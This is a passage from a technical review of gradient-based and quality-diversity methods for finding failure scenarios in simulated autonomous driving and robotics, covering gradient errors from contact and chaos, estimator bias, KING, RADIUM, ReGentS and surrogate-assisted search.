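For f, which is minus the final gap, the software returns the gradient (−1, 1.83, 3.13), the same as for the car with a fixed reaction time. The gradient of the overall trend is (1.50, 1.83, 1.88). The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is 0.68. A short step along the software's gradient still makes the failure worse, but by only about 55% of the predicted amount.

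When an agent chooses between separate actions, such as braking and steering, a small change in θ usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative through the choice is zero. Some driving tests leave the agent's choice out and differentiate only part of the computation.

Occlusion has a similar effect on sensors. If a parked van hides the lead car, each camera pixel shows either the van or the car, and its color jumps when the van's edge passes over it. The moment the car comes into view also shifts by whole frames, which creates another sawtooth. Researchers in differentiable rendering have developed methods for handling such edges, but Shu and colleagues know of no systematic study of gradients that pass through both visibility and contact.

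### Contact

The same error can arise in the physics model. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ball that moves toward a surface at constant speed, without gravity, and bounces off elastically. If the ball starts 1 cm farther away, it bounces later and ends 1 cm closer to the surface, so the correct derivative is −1. A simple simulator reverses the ball's velocity at the first time step after contact. A tiny change in the starting position doesn't change which step that is, so the derivative comes out as +1.

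Shorter time steps do not correct the sign. *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (2026) notes, citing earlier work by Stewart and Anitescu, that the gradients of a time-stepped simulation need not converge to the true ones even when its trajectories do. The differentiable simulator DiffTaichi fixes the ball example by estimating the time of impact and splitting the step there.

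Simulators such as MuJoCo, which is widely used in robotics, let objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that rises steeply as the overlap grows. This force is smooth, so shorter time steps improve the gradient, but realistically hard contacts need very short steps. Paulus and colleagues added a method that adjusts the step length to the estimated error. They also smoothed the conditional branches in the simulator's collision detection for boxes, cylinders and capsules. With both changes, the gradients for objects thrown onto a surface nearly matched finite differences.

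Even a perfect gradient can be uninformative until objects touch. In one study's billiard example, a force pushes the white ball, and the score depends on where the black ball ends up. If the white ball misses, the score's gradient with respect to the force is zero. The researchers therefore calculated the gradient as if the balls exerted a small force on each other at a distance. They left this force out of the simulation because a simulated four-legged robot hovered above the ground when they included it.

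A car tester can avoid most of these problems by scoring a run only up to the first contact. This isn't possible for the robot arm, which has to touch the cooking pot to do its job. Some gradients do not exist under any method. For example, if a dropped ball always comes to rest at the same place, its final position contains no information about the height it fell from.

### Long simulations

Each simulation step scales the effect of a change in the starting state. If every step increases a small difference by 1%, the difference grows about 54-fold in 400 steps and about 21,000-fold in 1,000. If every step shrinks it by 1%, only about 0.004% of it is left after 1,000 steps.

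A very large gradient can be correct and still be useless for a search. Suppose amplification increases the change in f per meter of initial gap from 1 m to 21,000 m. If f can vary by only 10 m in total, the slope can't stay that steep for more than half a millimeter. Any step of useful length goes far beyond the range where the gradient describes f.

Shu and colleagues measured this kind of growth with a simulated chain of masses and springs. They launched the chain at speeds that differed by about one millionth and compared the resulting gradients. When the chain bounced between two walls, the spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and the spread stayed roughly constant. They do not claim that the chain is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences keep growing exponentially, because they did not measure the rate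 of growth.

Rounding can spoil a gradient much sooner. In a second experiment on the chain, they calculated the same gradient in single and double precision. The cosine between the two was 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. At 80 steps, the single-precision score was still correct to about two parts in 10,000 and the gradient's length looked normal, so a tester who checked only these would have missed the problem. Graphics processors commonly run simulations in single precision, but the number of steps before rounding becomes a problem will differ between simulators.

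Robot-learning methods often limit the growth by following the gradient through only a short stretch of the simulation. This suits control inputs that act throughout a run, but it works less well for scenario parameters that act only at the start, such as the initial gap, because a gradient over only the last few steps never reaches them. A tester can instead start the scenario closer to the conflict.

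### Gradients of an average

Much of the debate about simulator gradients concerns improving controllers rather than finding failures. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to estimate the gradient of a controller's expected cost under random perturbation. The *first-order* estimate averages the simulator's gradients over runs with different noise. The *zeroth-order* estimate uses only the cost of each run. It multiplies each cost by the noise in that run, divides by the noise variance, and averages the results.

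The first-order estimate can fail, as it does for the crash flag. Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 m changes the initial gap of the near miss, and the tested car again has a fixed reaction time. A crash needs a gap at least 1.67 m shorter, so about 4.8% of runs crash. Shortening the planned gap raises this probability at a rate of about 10 percentage points per meter. But the flag's gradient is zero in every run, so the first-order estimate is always zero. Its variance is also zero, so the variance doesn't reveal the bias. The zeroth-order estimate is correct on average, though with 100 runs its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points per meter.

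Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory but often not in practice. If the flag rises from 0 to 1 over 1 cm, the slope there is 100 per meter, but only about one run in 1,000 lands on the ramp. There is a 90% chance that no run in a batch of 100 does, in which case the gradient estimate is again exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. One of their examples is friction, which many simulators approximate with a steep but continuous curve.

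They also found cases where the first-order estimate was unbiased but too noisy. In one task, a block had to push another block toward a goal, and the simulator modeled the contact between them as a spring. The first-order estimate worked better with a soft spring, but the zeroth-order estimate worked better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. On a double pendulum, which is chaotic, the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order estimate as the simulation got longer.

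Their *α-order estimator* mixes the two estimates:

α × (first-order estimate) + (1 − α) × (zeroth-order estimate).

The weight α is larger when the first-order estimate has lower variance than the zeroth-order estimate. If its variance is a quarter as large, α is 0.8. A biased estimate can also have low variance, so the method reduces α when the two estimates differ by more than a user-set tolerance. If there are too few runs to judge this, it uses the zeroth-order estimate alone. In a tennis task, a paddle controlled by 21 parameters had to bounce balls toward a target. Training with either the mixture or the zeroth-order estimate produced good controllers, but controllers trained with the first-order estimate still missed many balls, even though the simulator calculated the times of impact.

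DQD, however, usually needs the gradient of f at one scenario. If the simulator is deterministic, there is no average to estimate, so this kind of bias does not arise. The true gradient of the crash flag at the near miss is zero. But a flat score still gives the search no direction, the gradient on a steep ramp still misleads any step longer than the ramp's width, and in a chaotic system even a correct gradient is useful only for tiny steps. If the simulator or the tested agent is random and the tester wants the expected score, the 2022 results apply directly.

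In April 2026, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues narrowed the earlier conclusions by rerunning the original experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed that first-order estimates fail on the tasks with built-in discontinuities. The α-order estimator avoided these failures, but its tolerance had to be tuned for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. They proposed a different test for discontinuities, which worked with the same setting on all of these tasks.

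They then trained controllers for three standard simulated robots, a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". To make the problem harder, they raised the contact stiffness tenfold for the ant and fiftyfold for the hopper. Mixing the two estimates by variance alone, separately for each time step and action, worked best for both the ant and the hopper. The α-order estimator's safeguard against bias did not improve on ordinary mixing by variance. The stiff pushing task also turned out to suffer from variance, although the researchers had expected bias. Noise was therefore a bigger obstacle than bias on such tasks. A deterministic scenario has no such noise, so this finding is no reason to trust its gradient more.

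### What a wrong gradient does to the archive

In the pseudocode by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, CMA-MEGA simulates every branch before offering it to the archive, and the archive stores the simulated values of f and m. The gradient only determines where the branches are placed. If it predicts a collision and the simulation produces a near miss, the archive stores a near miss. As long as every branch runs in the real simulator, a wrong gradient wastes evaluations but cannot put a false failure in the archive.

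The tester loses that protection by changing the simulator to get better gradients and then scoring the branches with the changed version. With artificially soft contacts, a robot might drop a pot that it would hold in the original simulator. The method for the billiard balls avoids this by changing only the gradient calculation. Similarly, a tester can use the gradient of a smoothed crash score to choose steps, but use actual gaps or impact speeds for comparisons in the archive. Scoring branches with a learned model also removes the protection, because the model's errors can then enter the archive.

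Even with the real simulator, a bad gradient can make the search miss failures. An empty cell, or one that holds only a mild scenario, is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe there.

How much a wrong gradient harms the search depends on the kind of error. If the whole gradient of f has the wrong sign, CMA-MEGA can adapt by giving it a negative coefficient, but OMG-MEGA can't because it always uses a positive one. Neither algorithm can correct the gradient for the car that brakes by distance, because only one of the gradient's three entries has the wrong sign and a coefficient scales all three together.

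SQUAD is more vulnerable to gradient errors because it moves every scenario along the gradient and keeps the result even if the failure has become milder. A consistently wrong gradient can therefore degrade the whole population, even though the scores still come from the simulator.

The number of parameters also matters. With n parameters, the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 parameters and 0.33 for the nine in the joystick experiment. A gradient with a cosine of 0.3 is about ten times as well aligned as a random direction when there are 1,000 parameters, but no better aligned when there are nine. For the two braking cars, with three parameters, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.58, so the faulty gradient, with a cosine of 0.68, is hardly worth calculating.

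The cosine alone does not predict how well a search will do. Shu and colleagues compared two gradients for a simulator whose solver stopped early at each time step. One was the exact gradient of the calculation that ran, and the other came from the equation that the solver had only partly solved. With two solver passes per step, the median cosine between them was 0.51. Gradient descent did about equally well with both when the task was to reproduce a result from the same simulator, but when the target came from a fully solved simulation, the second gradient left about 240 times as much error as the first. A failure search has no such target, so neither result transfers directly, but a tester should judge a gradient by how well the search performs with it as well as by its cosine.

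### When a measure has no gradient

A measure with a zero gradient can still define an axis of the archive, but the search cannot steer along that axis. Suppose m₁ is the number of cars within 10 m of the tested car. A small step usually moves no car across the 10 m boundary, so the gradient is zero and the coefficient c₁ has no effect on the branches. The count then changes only as a side effect of steps along the other gradients, or after a restart from another cell. CMA-ES still adapts c₁, although the ranking contains no information about it.

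If f is a crash flag and every measure is a count, all the gradients are zero. In code that skips zero gradients, every branch is then a copy of the current scenario. CMA-MEGA runs a batch of identical simulations, finds no change in the archive, and restarts from another scenario, where the same thing probably happens.

The damage depends on how easily random changes alter the measure. In the sphere benchmark with 1,000 parameters, random noise filled little of the archive, but it might be enough to cover the missing axis in a scenario with nine parameters. A tester could therefore create some of the candidates by random variation, as MAP-Elites does.

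Another solution is to replace the count with a smooth approximation, in which each car contributes a sigmoid of its distance instead of 0 or 1. For cars at 8, 9.5, 12 and 30 m, with a width of 1 m, the contributions are 0.88, 0.62, 0.12 and practically 0. They add up to 1.62, while the actual count is 2. The gradient of this sum pulls the third car closer but barely affects the fourth. As with smoothed crash scores, the archive should still sort scenarios by the actual count. The approximation also can't add a car to the scenario.

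### Checks a tester can run

Finite differences are the standard test of a gradient, and they don't require perturbing each parameter separately. The tester picks a random unit vector d and simulates θ + εd and θ − εd. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2ε, should match the dot product of ∇f and d. The same two runs also test the gradients of all the measures, however many parameters the scenario has. Repeating the test with several directions and scenarios makes it unlikely that an error is missed by chance.

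Shu and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for the step size ε, because steps that are too long or too short distort finite differences. They also advise running the test with the simulator's normal settings, since a gradient may be accurate only when the solver runs more iterations than it does in the search.

A gradient can pass this test and still be misleading. Suppose the car that brakes by distance starts with a gap of 29.96 m. If the tester varies that gap by 1 cm either way, the final gap changes with a slope of 1, which exactly matches the software's gradient. If the tester varies it by 1 m, the slope is −1.5. The software differentiated the program correctly, but its gradient doesn't predict the effect of a 1 m step. A tester needs to check both sizes, with the larger ε set to the length of the steps in the search.

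The larger test takes almost no extra computation in CMA-MEGA, which already simulates every branch. The predicted change in f is the dot product of the step and ∇f before normalization. The table compares predicted and simulated changes for the four branches from the near miss. For the distance trigger, the table leaves out the delay until the next time step, which could add as much as about 0.2 m.

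| Coefficients (f, headway, stopping distance) | Predicted rise in f | Simulated, 1 s reaction time | Simulated, distance trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.68 m | 1.36 m | 1.07 m |
| (1, −1, 0) | 5.84 m | 5.95 m | 2.72 m |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2.46 m | 2.51 m | 1.73 m |
| (1, 0, −1) | 5.05 m | 4.15 m | 1.80 m |

The simulated changes are 81% to 102% of the predictions with a fixed reaction time, and 36% to 70% with the distance trigger. The software returns the same gradient for both cars, so the difference appears only in the simulations.

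The measures need the same comparison, because a search with a good gradient for f but a poor one for m finds severe failures in unexpected cells. In the second branch, the gradient predicts a headway of 1.36 s and the simulation gives 1.37 s. Headway depends only on the starting state, so the distance trigger doesn't affect it.

If predictions and simulations disagree, the tester can shorten the steps. If agreement improves steadily as the steps shrink, they were too long for the curvature of f, and a smaller σ_g may be enough. If agreement stays poor, the gradient is probably wrong. If agreement appears only at very short steps, the score may have a sawtooth or a steep ramp, and those steps may be too short to explore the archive.

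To help locate the problem, the tester can record the share of scenarios with a gradient of exactly zero, separately for f and each measure. This reveals flags, counts and missing contacts. For long simulations, the tester can also rerun some scenarios and recalculate their gradients, both in double precision. In the experiment with the chain of masses, calculating only the gradient in double precision did not help, because the errors came from the single-precision trajectory.

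## Must the whole pipeline be differentiable?

A search can get useful gradients from a pipeline even if parts of it are not differentiable. Researchers who use gradients to find driving failures often differentiate only the motion of the other vehicles, not the tested agent or its sensors. Their methods follow the gradient of a failure score or a failure probability. None of them branches along measure gradients, and most are not quality-diversity search. The results therefore provide evidence about how well partial gradients lead to failures, but little evidence about how well they would fill an archive.

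### A simpler car inside the gradient

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with realistic sensor data but no derivatives. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) works around this by replacing CARLA's vehicle dynamics with a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores forces such as tire slip. In a common version, the car's heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan δ, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. With L = 2.8 m and the wheels turned by 1°, a car at 10 m/s turns by about 3.6° per second. Such formulas are smooth, so automatic differentiation works well on them.

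KING starts from ordinary traffic without a collision. The scenario parameters θ are the acceleration and steering of each of the other vehicles at every time step, while the starting positions stay fixed. A run lasts 20 s with four steps per second, so a scenario with four other vehicles has 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 parameters.

The search minimizes a cost C with three terms. The main term is the distance between the tested car and one other vehicle, averaged over the run. KING uses the vehicle with the smallest average, so this term doesn't draw the others toward the tested car. The other two terms penalize the other vehicles for coming too close to each other and for leaving the road. In each iteration, KING simulates the scenario with the agent reacting, calculates the gradient of C and adjusts the other vehicles' actions. It stops at the first collision with the tested car.

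### The direct and the indirect path

Let s⁰ₜ be the state of the tested car at time t and sⁱₜ the state of another vehicle i. The parameters affect the cost through both:

dC/dθ = Σ (∂C/∂sⁱₜ)(dsⁱₜ/dθ) + Σ (∂C/∂s⁰ₜ)(ds⁰ₜ/dθ).

The first sum, over all times and other vehicles, is the *direct path*. Another vehicle's actions change its position, and so its distance from the tested car. The second sum is the *indirect path*. When another vehicle moves, the tested car's sensor readings change, so the agent acts differently and the tested car ends up in a different place. Calculating ds⁰ₜ/dθ therefore requires derivatives of the agent and of the renderer, which turns the state into sensor readings.

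KING treats the tested car's path as fixed when computing the gradient, setting ds⁰ₜ/dθ to zero, so neither the agent nor the renderer has to be differentiable. The next simulation still includes the agent's actual reaction.

In the braking example, suppose the search varies only the lead car's braking rate a. If the tested car's path is held fixed, each extra m/s² of braking raises the failure score by 3.13 m, which is correct for a car with a fixed reaction time. For the car that brakes by distance, the true slope is only 1.88, because it reacts earlier when the lead car brakes harder. Holding the path fixed therefore overstates the effect but gives the right sign.

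Now suppose the tested car waits 1 s and then brakes at the same rate as the lead car. Both cars need the same braking distance, so the final gap is g − v = 10 m however hard the lead car brakes. The true slope is zero, but the direct path still gives 3.13, so the search would keep increasing the lead car's braking without changing the final gap. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path matters more for agents that are harder to attack, and this car is an extreme case.

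### What KING gained

The researchers attacked two agents that had learned to drive by imitating an expert. AIM-BEV plans from a top-down map of the road and the vehicles. A differentiable program can draw this map, so the researchers could calculate the full gradient and compare it with the direct path. TransFuser uses camera and LiDAR data from CARLA, which is not differentiable, so they could use only the direct path.

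The KING paper compared KING with five black-box methods on AIM-BEV, using 80 routes with one, two or four other vehicles. Each search had 180 s on one graphics processor. A search succeeded if it made the tested car collide while the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit each other. The table leaves out two baselines, Bayesian optimization and a greedy random search called SimBA, which had overall success rates of 65.00% and 64.17%.

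| Method | 1 vehicle | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 1.90 |
| KING, both paths | 78.75% | 72.50% | 76.25% | 75.83% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD (estimated gradients) | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | 4.43 |

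The paper reports a success rate 20% higher than that of black-box optimization. This is a relative gain over CMA-ES, the best baseline. KING succeeded in 198 of 240 searches and CMA-ES in 164, a difference of about 14 percentage points.

Random search did almost as well as CMA-ES, so many of these collisions were easy to find. The time limit also allowed CMA-ES only about 130 iterations, too few to learn the shape of a Gaussian over hundreds of parameters. Gradients helped most in the harder searches. KING and CMA-ES took about equally long to find collisions in half of the scenarios (7.8 s and 8.2 s). CMA-ES was slightly faster with one other vehicle, but with four other vehicles, KING took 6.4 s and CMA-ES took 9.4 s.

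The full gradient did worse than the direct path because it took longer to calculate. In 180 s, KING could complete about 95 iterations with the direct path and 55 with the full gradient. The comparison fixed the time, so it doesn't show which gradient is better per iteration.

With four other vehicles, KING also made TransFuser collide in about 80% of scenarios, without using derivatives from the cameras or LiDAR. For each agent, a rule-based expert driver could not find a solution to about 20% of the scenarios.

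The collisions were varied, and Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the solvable ones into six groups, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and side impacts at intersections. But they sorted them after the search, and no term in the cost function rewards a new kind of collision. Much of the variety probably came from the different routes and starting traffic.

### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

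Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, get variety by sampling scenarios instead of looking for the worst one. With a failure threshold f*, they draw scenarios from a distribution proportional to

p₀(θ) × exp(−[f* − f(θ)]₊),

where p₀ is the probability of the scenario before any testing. The function [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and levels off at −1 when x is negative. A scenario exactly at the threshold therefore has a weight of p₀, and one that falls 2 points short has 14% of that. Even a far worse failure gets at most 2.7 times p₀, so a common failure can outweigh a rare disaster. The search begins with ordinary scenarios and gradually strengthens the exponential term, which makes it less likely to settle on a single kind of failure.

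The gradient-based version proposes a new scenario by taking a step along the gradient of the logarithm of this distribution and adding random noise. It then accepts or rejects the proposal using a rule that keeps the samples consistent with the distribution. The gradient-free version uses the same procedure with the gradient set to zero. Neither version uses behavior measures or an archive.

RADIUM alternates between finding failures and repairing the agent. Repairing an agent that drives from images means changing its network's weights, which requires a gradient through that network. Dawson and colleagues note that KING's shortcut, which avoids computing this gradient, is enough to find failures but cannot repair such an agent. They wrote their own differentiable simulator and renderer because CARLA is not differentiable and no ready-made environment combined the two.

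The researchers report costs up to 10 times lower than with gradient-free methods, and convergence in up to half as many iterations. These figures describe the repaired agents, tested on 1,000 random scenarios. They are indirect evidence about failure search because they don't measure how many failures each version found or how varied those failures were.

The benefit also differed between tasks. On tasks without cameras, gradient-based methods produced agents with lower failure rates and lower costs. On tasks with cameras or depth images, ordinary gradient descent against adversarial scenarios was no better than a gradient-free search. Dawson and colleagues think that objects hiding one another may have made the renderer's gradients unreliable. The gradient-based version of RADIUM still did better on some of these tasks, which they attribute to its ability to reject bad steps.

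The table shows how much longer one simulation took when the program also calculated gradients. For tasks with a small and a large version, the small one comes first.

| Task | Images | Scenario parameters | Time with gradients ÷ time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid with damaged lines | No | 20; 80 | 1.4; 1.3 |
| Drone formation in wind | No | 1,280; 1,280 | 1.7; 1.1 |
| Robots searching for hiders | No | 100; 200 | 2.4; 2.3 |
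| Overtaking on a highway | Yes | 20 | 2.5 |
| Crossing an intersection | Yes | 30 | 3.0 |
| Drone among obstacles | Yes | 12 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Grasping an object | Yes | 4 | 1.1 |

The ratios for the shortest simulations are rough because their running times varied a lot. All methods had the same number of samples, but their running times were not equalized. Even if gradients halved the number of iterations on the drone task with obstacles, the search would still take more than twice as long as one without gradients.

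The camera tasks also had at most 30 scenario parameters, so gradients had less of an advantage there even if the renderer was accurate. Only the gradient-based version included what the paper calls quenching rounds, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the gradient's effect.

### Recorded traffic in a differentiable simulator

Waymax is a differentiable simulator that starts from traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used it to rebuild KING with up to 32 vehicles per scenario. Waymax supplied exact gradients for the whole run, so the rebuilt version didn't need a separate proxy for CARLA.

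KING's success rate was nevertheless much lower than in CARLA. It produced collisions in 49% of the recorded scenarios that initially had none, compared with about 80% in the original study. The traffic and the trained agent also differed, so the drop is weak evidence of how the two simulators compare. But it shows that a differentiable simulator is not enough to make the search succeed.

Yin and colleagues found that following the gradient can steer a vehicle away from a collision. Suppose the tested car and another car 20 m ahead both drive at 10 m/s, and the car ahead points 5° to the left. After 1 s, the distance between them is 19.98 m. At 10°, the distance would be 19.92 m, because the car ahead would move less far forward. Following the gradient to reduce the distance therefore turns the car ahead further left. Repeated steps send it off the road or into other traffic, although it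 could have caused a collision by braking.

This gradient is correct for small changes, so a finite-difference check would not reveal the problem. ReGentS cancels the steering update when a vehicle is ahead of the tested car and already turning away. It also excludes parked vehicles and those likely to hit the tested car from behind, since the tested car often can't avoid such a collision. These rules raised the success rate to 60%. Yin and colleagues point out that the variety of the resulting trajectories depends only on the optimizer and its settings.

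Other researchers have mostly used Waymax's gradients for training. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) trained driving controllers with them, after changing some of the simulator's dynamics operations to give better gradients. In *Dream to Drive* (2025), Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues added planning and the prediction of future states. They wrote that differentiable driving simulators had previously been used only to train controllers, a claim that overlooks ReGentS.

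### Gradient-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work still uses KING's bicycle model. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added the speed difference between the vehicles to the cost and reported a success rate 2% higher than KING's and 25% higher than that of black-box methods. Its success rate with one other vehicle is 86.25%, the same as KING's in 2022.

Their evidence for greater variety is also doubtful. They report an entropy of 2.84 bits for the types of collision, compared with 2.51 for KING, where a higher value means a more even spread across types. But one of their ten types makes up 52.11% of the collisions, which limits the entropy to at most 2.52 bits. Either the reported entropy and the percentage come from different sets of scenarios, or one of them is wrong.

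Several newer methods steer a *diffusion model*, which generates traffic by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes methods that shift each step along the gradient of a chosen objective. One of them, DiffScene, combines objectives for collision risk, hindering the tested car, and realism. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers one vehicle against a planner in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving. The planner is a black box that reacts during the simulation, so this method doesn't need derivatives of the tested agent either.

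*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a different part of the chain, the denoising steps that turn noise into video. It searches for failures in a *video world model*, a learned simulator that generates video of what might follow a robot's actions. The search adjusts the model's initial noise, which has about a million values in the driving version. A second model scores how likely the video is to show a described failure, such as a collision. An exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. *StressDream* instead calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the finished video and applies it, scaled by a constant, to the noise. The method raised the share of high-impact outcomes detected from 54% to 94%.

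Many failure searches still use no gradients. *Challenger*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, samples trajectories, scores them, and varies the best ones. It includes a bicycle model only to make the trajectories physically possible. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses gradient-free optimization to find small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, importance sampling and fuzzing as ways to search for dangerous scenarios by optimization.

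### Gradients inside MAP-Elites

The work closest to DQD is *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026), in which Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues combined gradient-based attacks with a MAP-Elites archive. They attacked two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so they replaced only the image-processing part of each planner with a small network that reads the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. Gradients then pass through both the bicycle model and the planner, so unlike KING's gradients, these include an approximation of the agent's reaction.

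The archive has 5 × 5 cells, defined by the attacking vehicle's approach angle and the contact time-gap, which concerns how closely the two vehicles' arrival times match. Each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the tested car. For each starting scene, the search runs up to 60 optimizations of 40 gradient steps each.

These steps follow only a collision objective, which also includes terms for timing and realism. The measures determine where an attack is stored, but the method doesn't branch along their gradients, so it resembles the algorithms in the 2021 experiments that followed only the objective's gradient. At the end it keeps only one attack per starting scene, so the archive is a means of finding good attacks rather than the result.

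Seyam and colleagues then trained each planner on 50 of the scenes. In a separate closed-loop test, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and they estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take about 4,300. Most of that difference comes from avoiding the renderer, and a gradient-free search could also avoid it by using the simplified planner.

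As of October 2026, no published work appears to run CMA-MEGA directly on a differentiable simulator to find failures. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied CMA-MEGA to simulated robots, but used estimated gradients and searched for varied controllers rather than failures. CMA-MEGA lost much of the advantage it had with exact gradients. According to the paper, CMA-MEGA is limited on tasks where improving the objective is harder than exploring the measures.

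### Which measures could use KING's gradient?

The rest of this section analyzes how KING and DQD could be combined and reports no experiment. KING already supplies a gradient with respect to hundreds of parameters, and CMA-MEGA would also need a gradient for each measure. Three natural measures for collisions are closing speed, approach angle and time to collision. All three are simple functions of the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings, so the bicycle model can supply their derivatives. The direct path ignores the agent's reaction, and the measures differ in how much they depend on that reaction.

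*Closing speed* is the rate at which the distance between the vehicles shrinks. It depends on the tested car's speed, and therefore on when and how hard the agent brakes. *Time to collision* is the distance divided by the closing speed, so the agent's reaction affects both. *Approach angle*, the difference between the vehicles' headings, depends on the reaction only if the agent steers. The direct path therefore gives nearly the whole gradient of the approach angle when the agent brakes in its lane, but not when it swerves.

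The table shows these effects in the braking example, for the car that starts braking at a gap of 26 m. The measures are taken 1.5 s after the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s². The last two columns show the change for each extra m/s² of braking, again ignoring the small delay until the next time step.

| Quantity | Value | Direct path only | With the agent's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 9 m/s | +1.50 m/s | +1.13 m/s |
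| Time to collision | 2.42 s | −0.53 s | −0.41 s |
| Approach angle | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Failure score (minus the final gap) | −1.67 m | +3.13 m | +1.88 m |

The direct path overstates the effect on closing speed and time to collision by about a third, and on the failure score by two thirds. The error is larger for the score because the agent has had only half a second to brake when the measures are taken, but brakes to a standstill before the final gap is known. KING's gradient is therefore more accurate for measures taken early in a conflict than for those taken late, and the same applies to the failure objective. Impact speed would rank collisions by severity, but it depends on all the agent's braking before contact.

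The tester also has to choose carefully when to measure. At the closest point of a near miss, the distance has stopped shrinking, so the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is undefined. A collision has a clear moment of contact, but that moment shifts with θ. If the program records the state at the first time step after contact, the gradient leaves out the effect of this shift, as it did for the bouncing ball. If a vehicle turns at 3.6° per second, contact half a second later changes the approach angle by 1.8°, and the gradient would not include this change.

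The smallest time to collision during the run avoids this problem, as does the largest closing speed. A quantity momentarily stops changing at its minimum or maximum, so measuring it slightly earlier or later has almost no effect on its value. Both measures can still jump if the minimum or maximum moves to another vehicle or a different part of the run. Approach angle has no such fix, but the error is small if both vehicles keep steady headings near contact.

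KING's cost would also need to change. It averages the distance over the whole run, which rewards a vehicle for staying close even if it never threatens a collision. Its penalties for leaving the road or hitting other traffic can guide the gradient, but the archive should reject any scenario in which either happens. Otherwise, a cell could contain a severe crash that was only possible because a car drove across a field. KING also stops at the first collision, but a QD search would have to continue until it had filled the other cells.

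Adding approach angle as a measure might reduce the steering problem that Yin and colleagues found. Some of CMA-MEGA's branches would then turn the vehicle back toward the tested car. If those branches filled empty archive cells, they would rank highly even when the distance gradient pointed the other way.

KING's reason for ignoring the indirect path would also be weaker with CMA-MEGA. KING calculates a gradient after every simulation, so a slower gradient takes up much of its allotted time. CMA-MEGA with 36 branches calculates gradients after only one simulation in 37. Judging by KING's running times, a simulation takes about 1.4 s, a direct gradient adds about 0.5 s, and a full gradient adds about 1.9 s. With two measures, one iteration would need about 51 s for the simulations, plus 1.6 s for three direct gradients or 5.7 s for three full ones. Full gradients would lengthen an iteration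 by only about 8%, provided the agent and the renderer are differentiable and the simulations run one after another.

At that speed, KING's budget of 180 s would allow only three iterations of CMA-MEGA. A tester would need a longer budget, fewer branches or many simulations in parallel. If the branches use the bicycle model, the tester should also rerun the archived failures with CARLA's vehicle dynamics, because a car that slides on its tires may not have the collision that the simpler model predicts.

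## Can a learned surrogate supply the gradients?

When a simulator has no useful derivatives, a tester can train a neural network, called a *surrogate*, to predict a scenario's outcome, and differentiate the network instead. Nikolaidis writes that scenario generation "is not a DQD problem", because the gradients are usually missing. He proposes a surrogate that predicts f and m from the scenario parameters θ. Automatic differentiation then gives the gradients of the predictions.

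The network stands in for the simulator, the sensors and the tested agent, so the tester doesn't have to differentiate any of them. But its gradients are those of its predictions, which may differ from the real f and m. The tester also has to retrain the network whenever the agent changes.

### The inner and the outer loop

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm called Differentiable Surrogate Assisted Scenario Generation (DSAS). DSAS alternates between searching on the surrogate and running scenarios in the simulator.

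The inner loop runs CMA-MAEGA, the gradient search with gradually rising thresholds, without simulating anything. The network predicts f, m and their gradients at the current scenario. CMA-MAEGA makes its branches from these gradients, and the network predicts the values of each branch. All these scenarios go into a *surrogate archive*, sorted by their predicted values.

The outer loop then checks a sample of them:

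1. Select scenarios from the surrogate archive.
2. Repair any that break the rules of the task, for example because two objects overlap.
3. Run each one in the simulator to get the true f and m.
4. Offer it to a second archive, the *ground-truth archive*, under its true values.
5. Add it to the training data and retrain the network.

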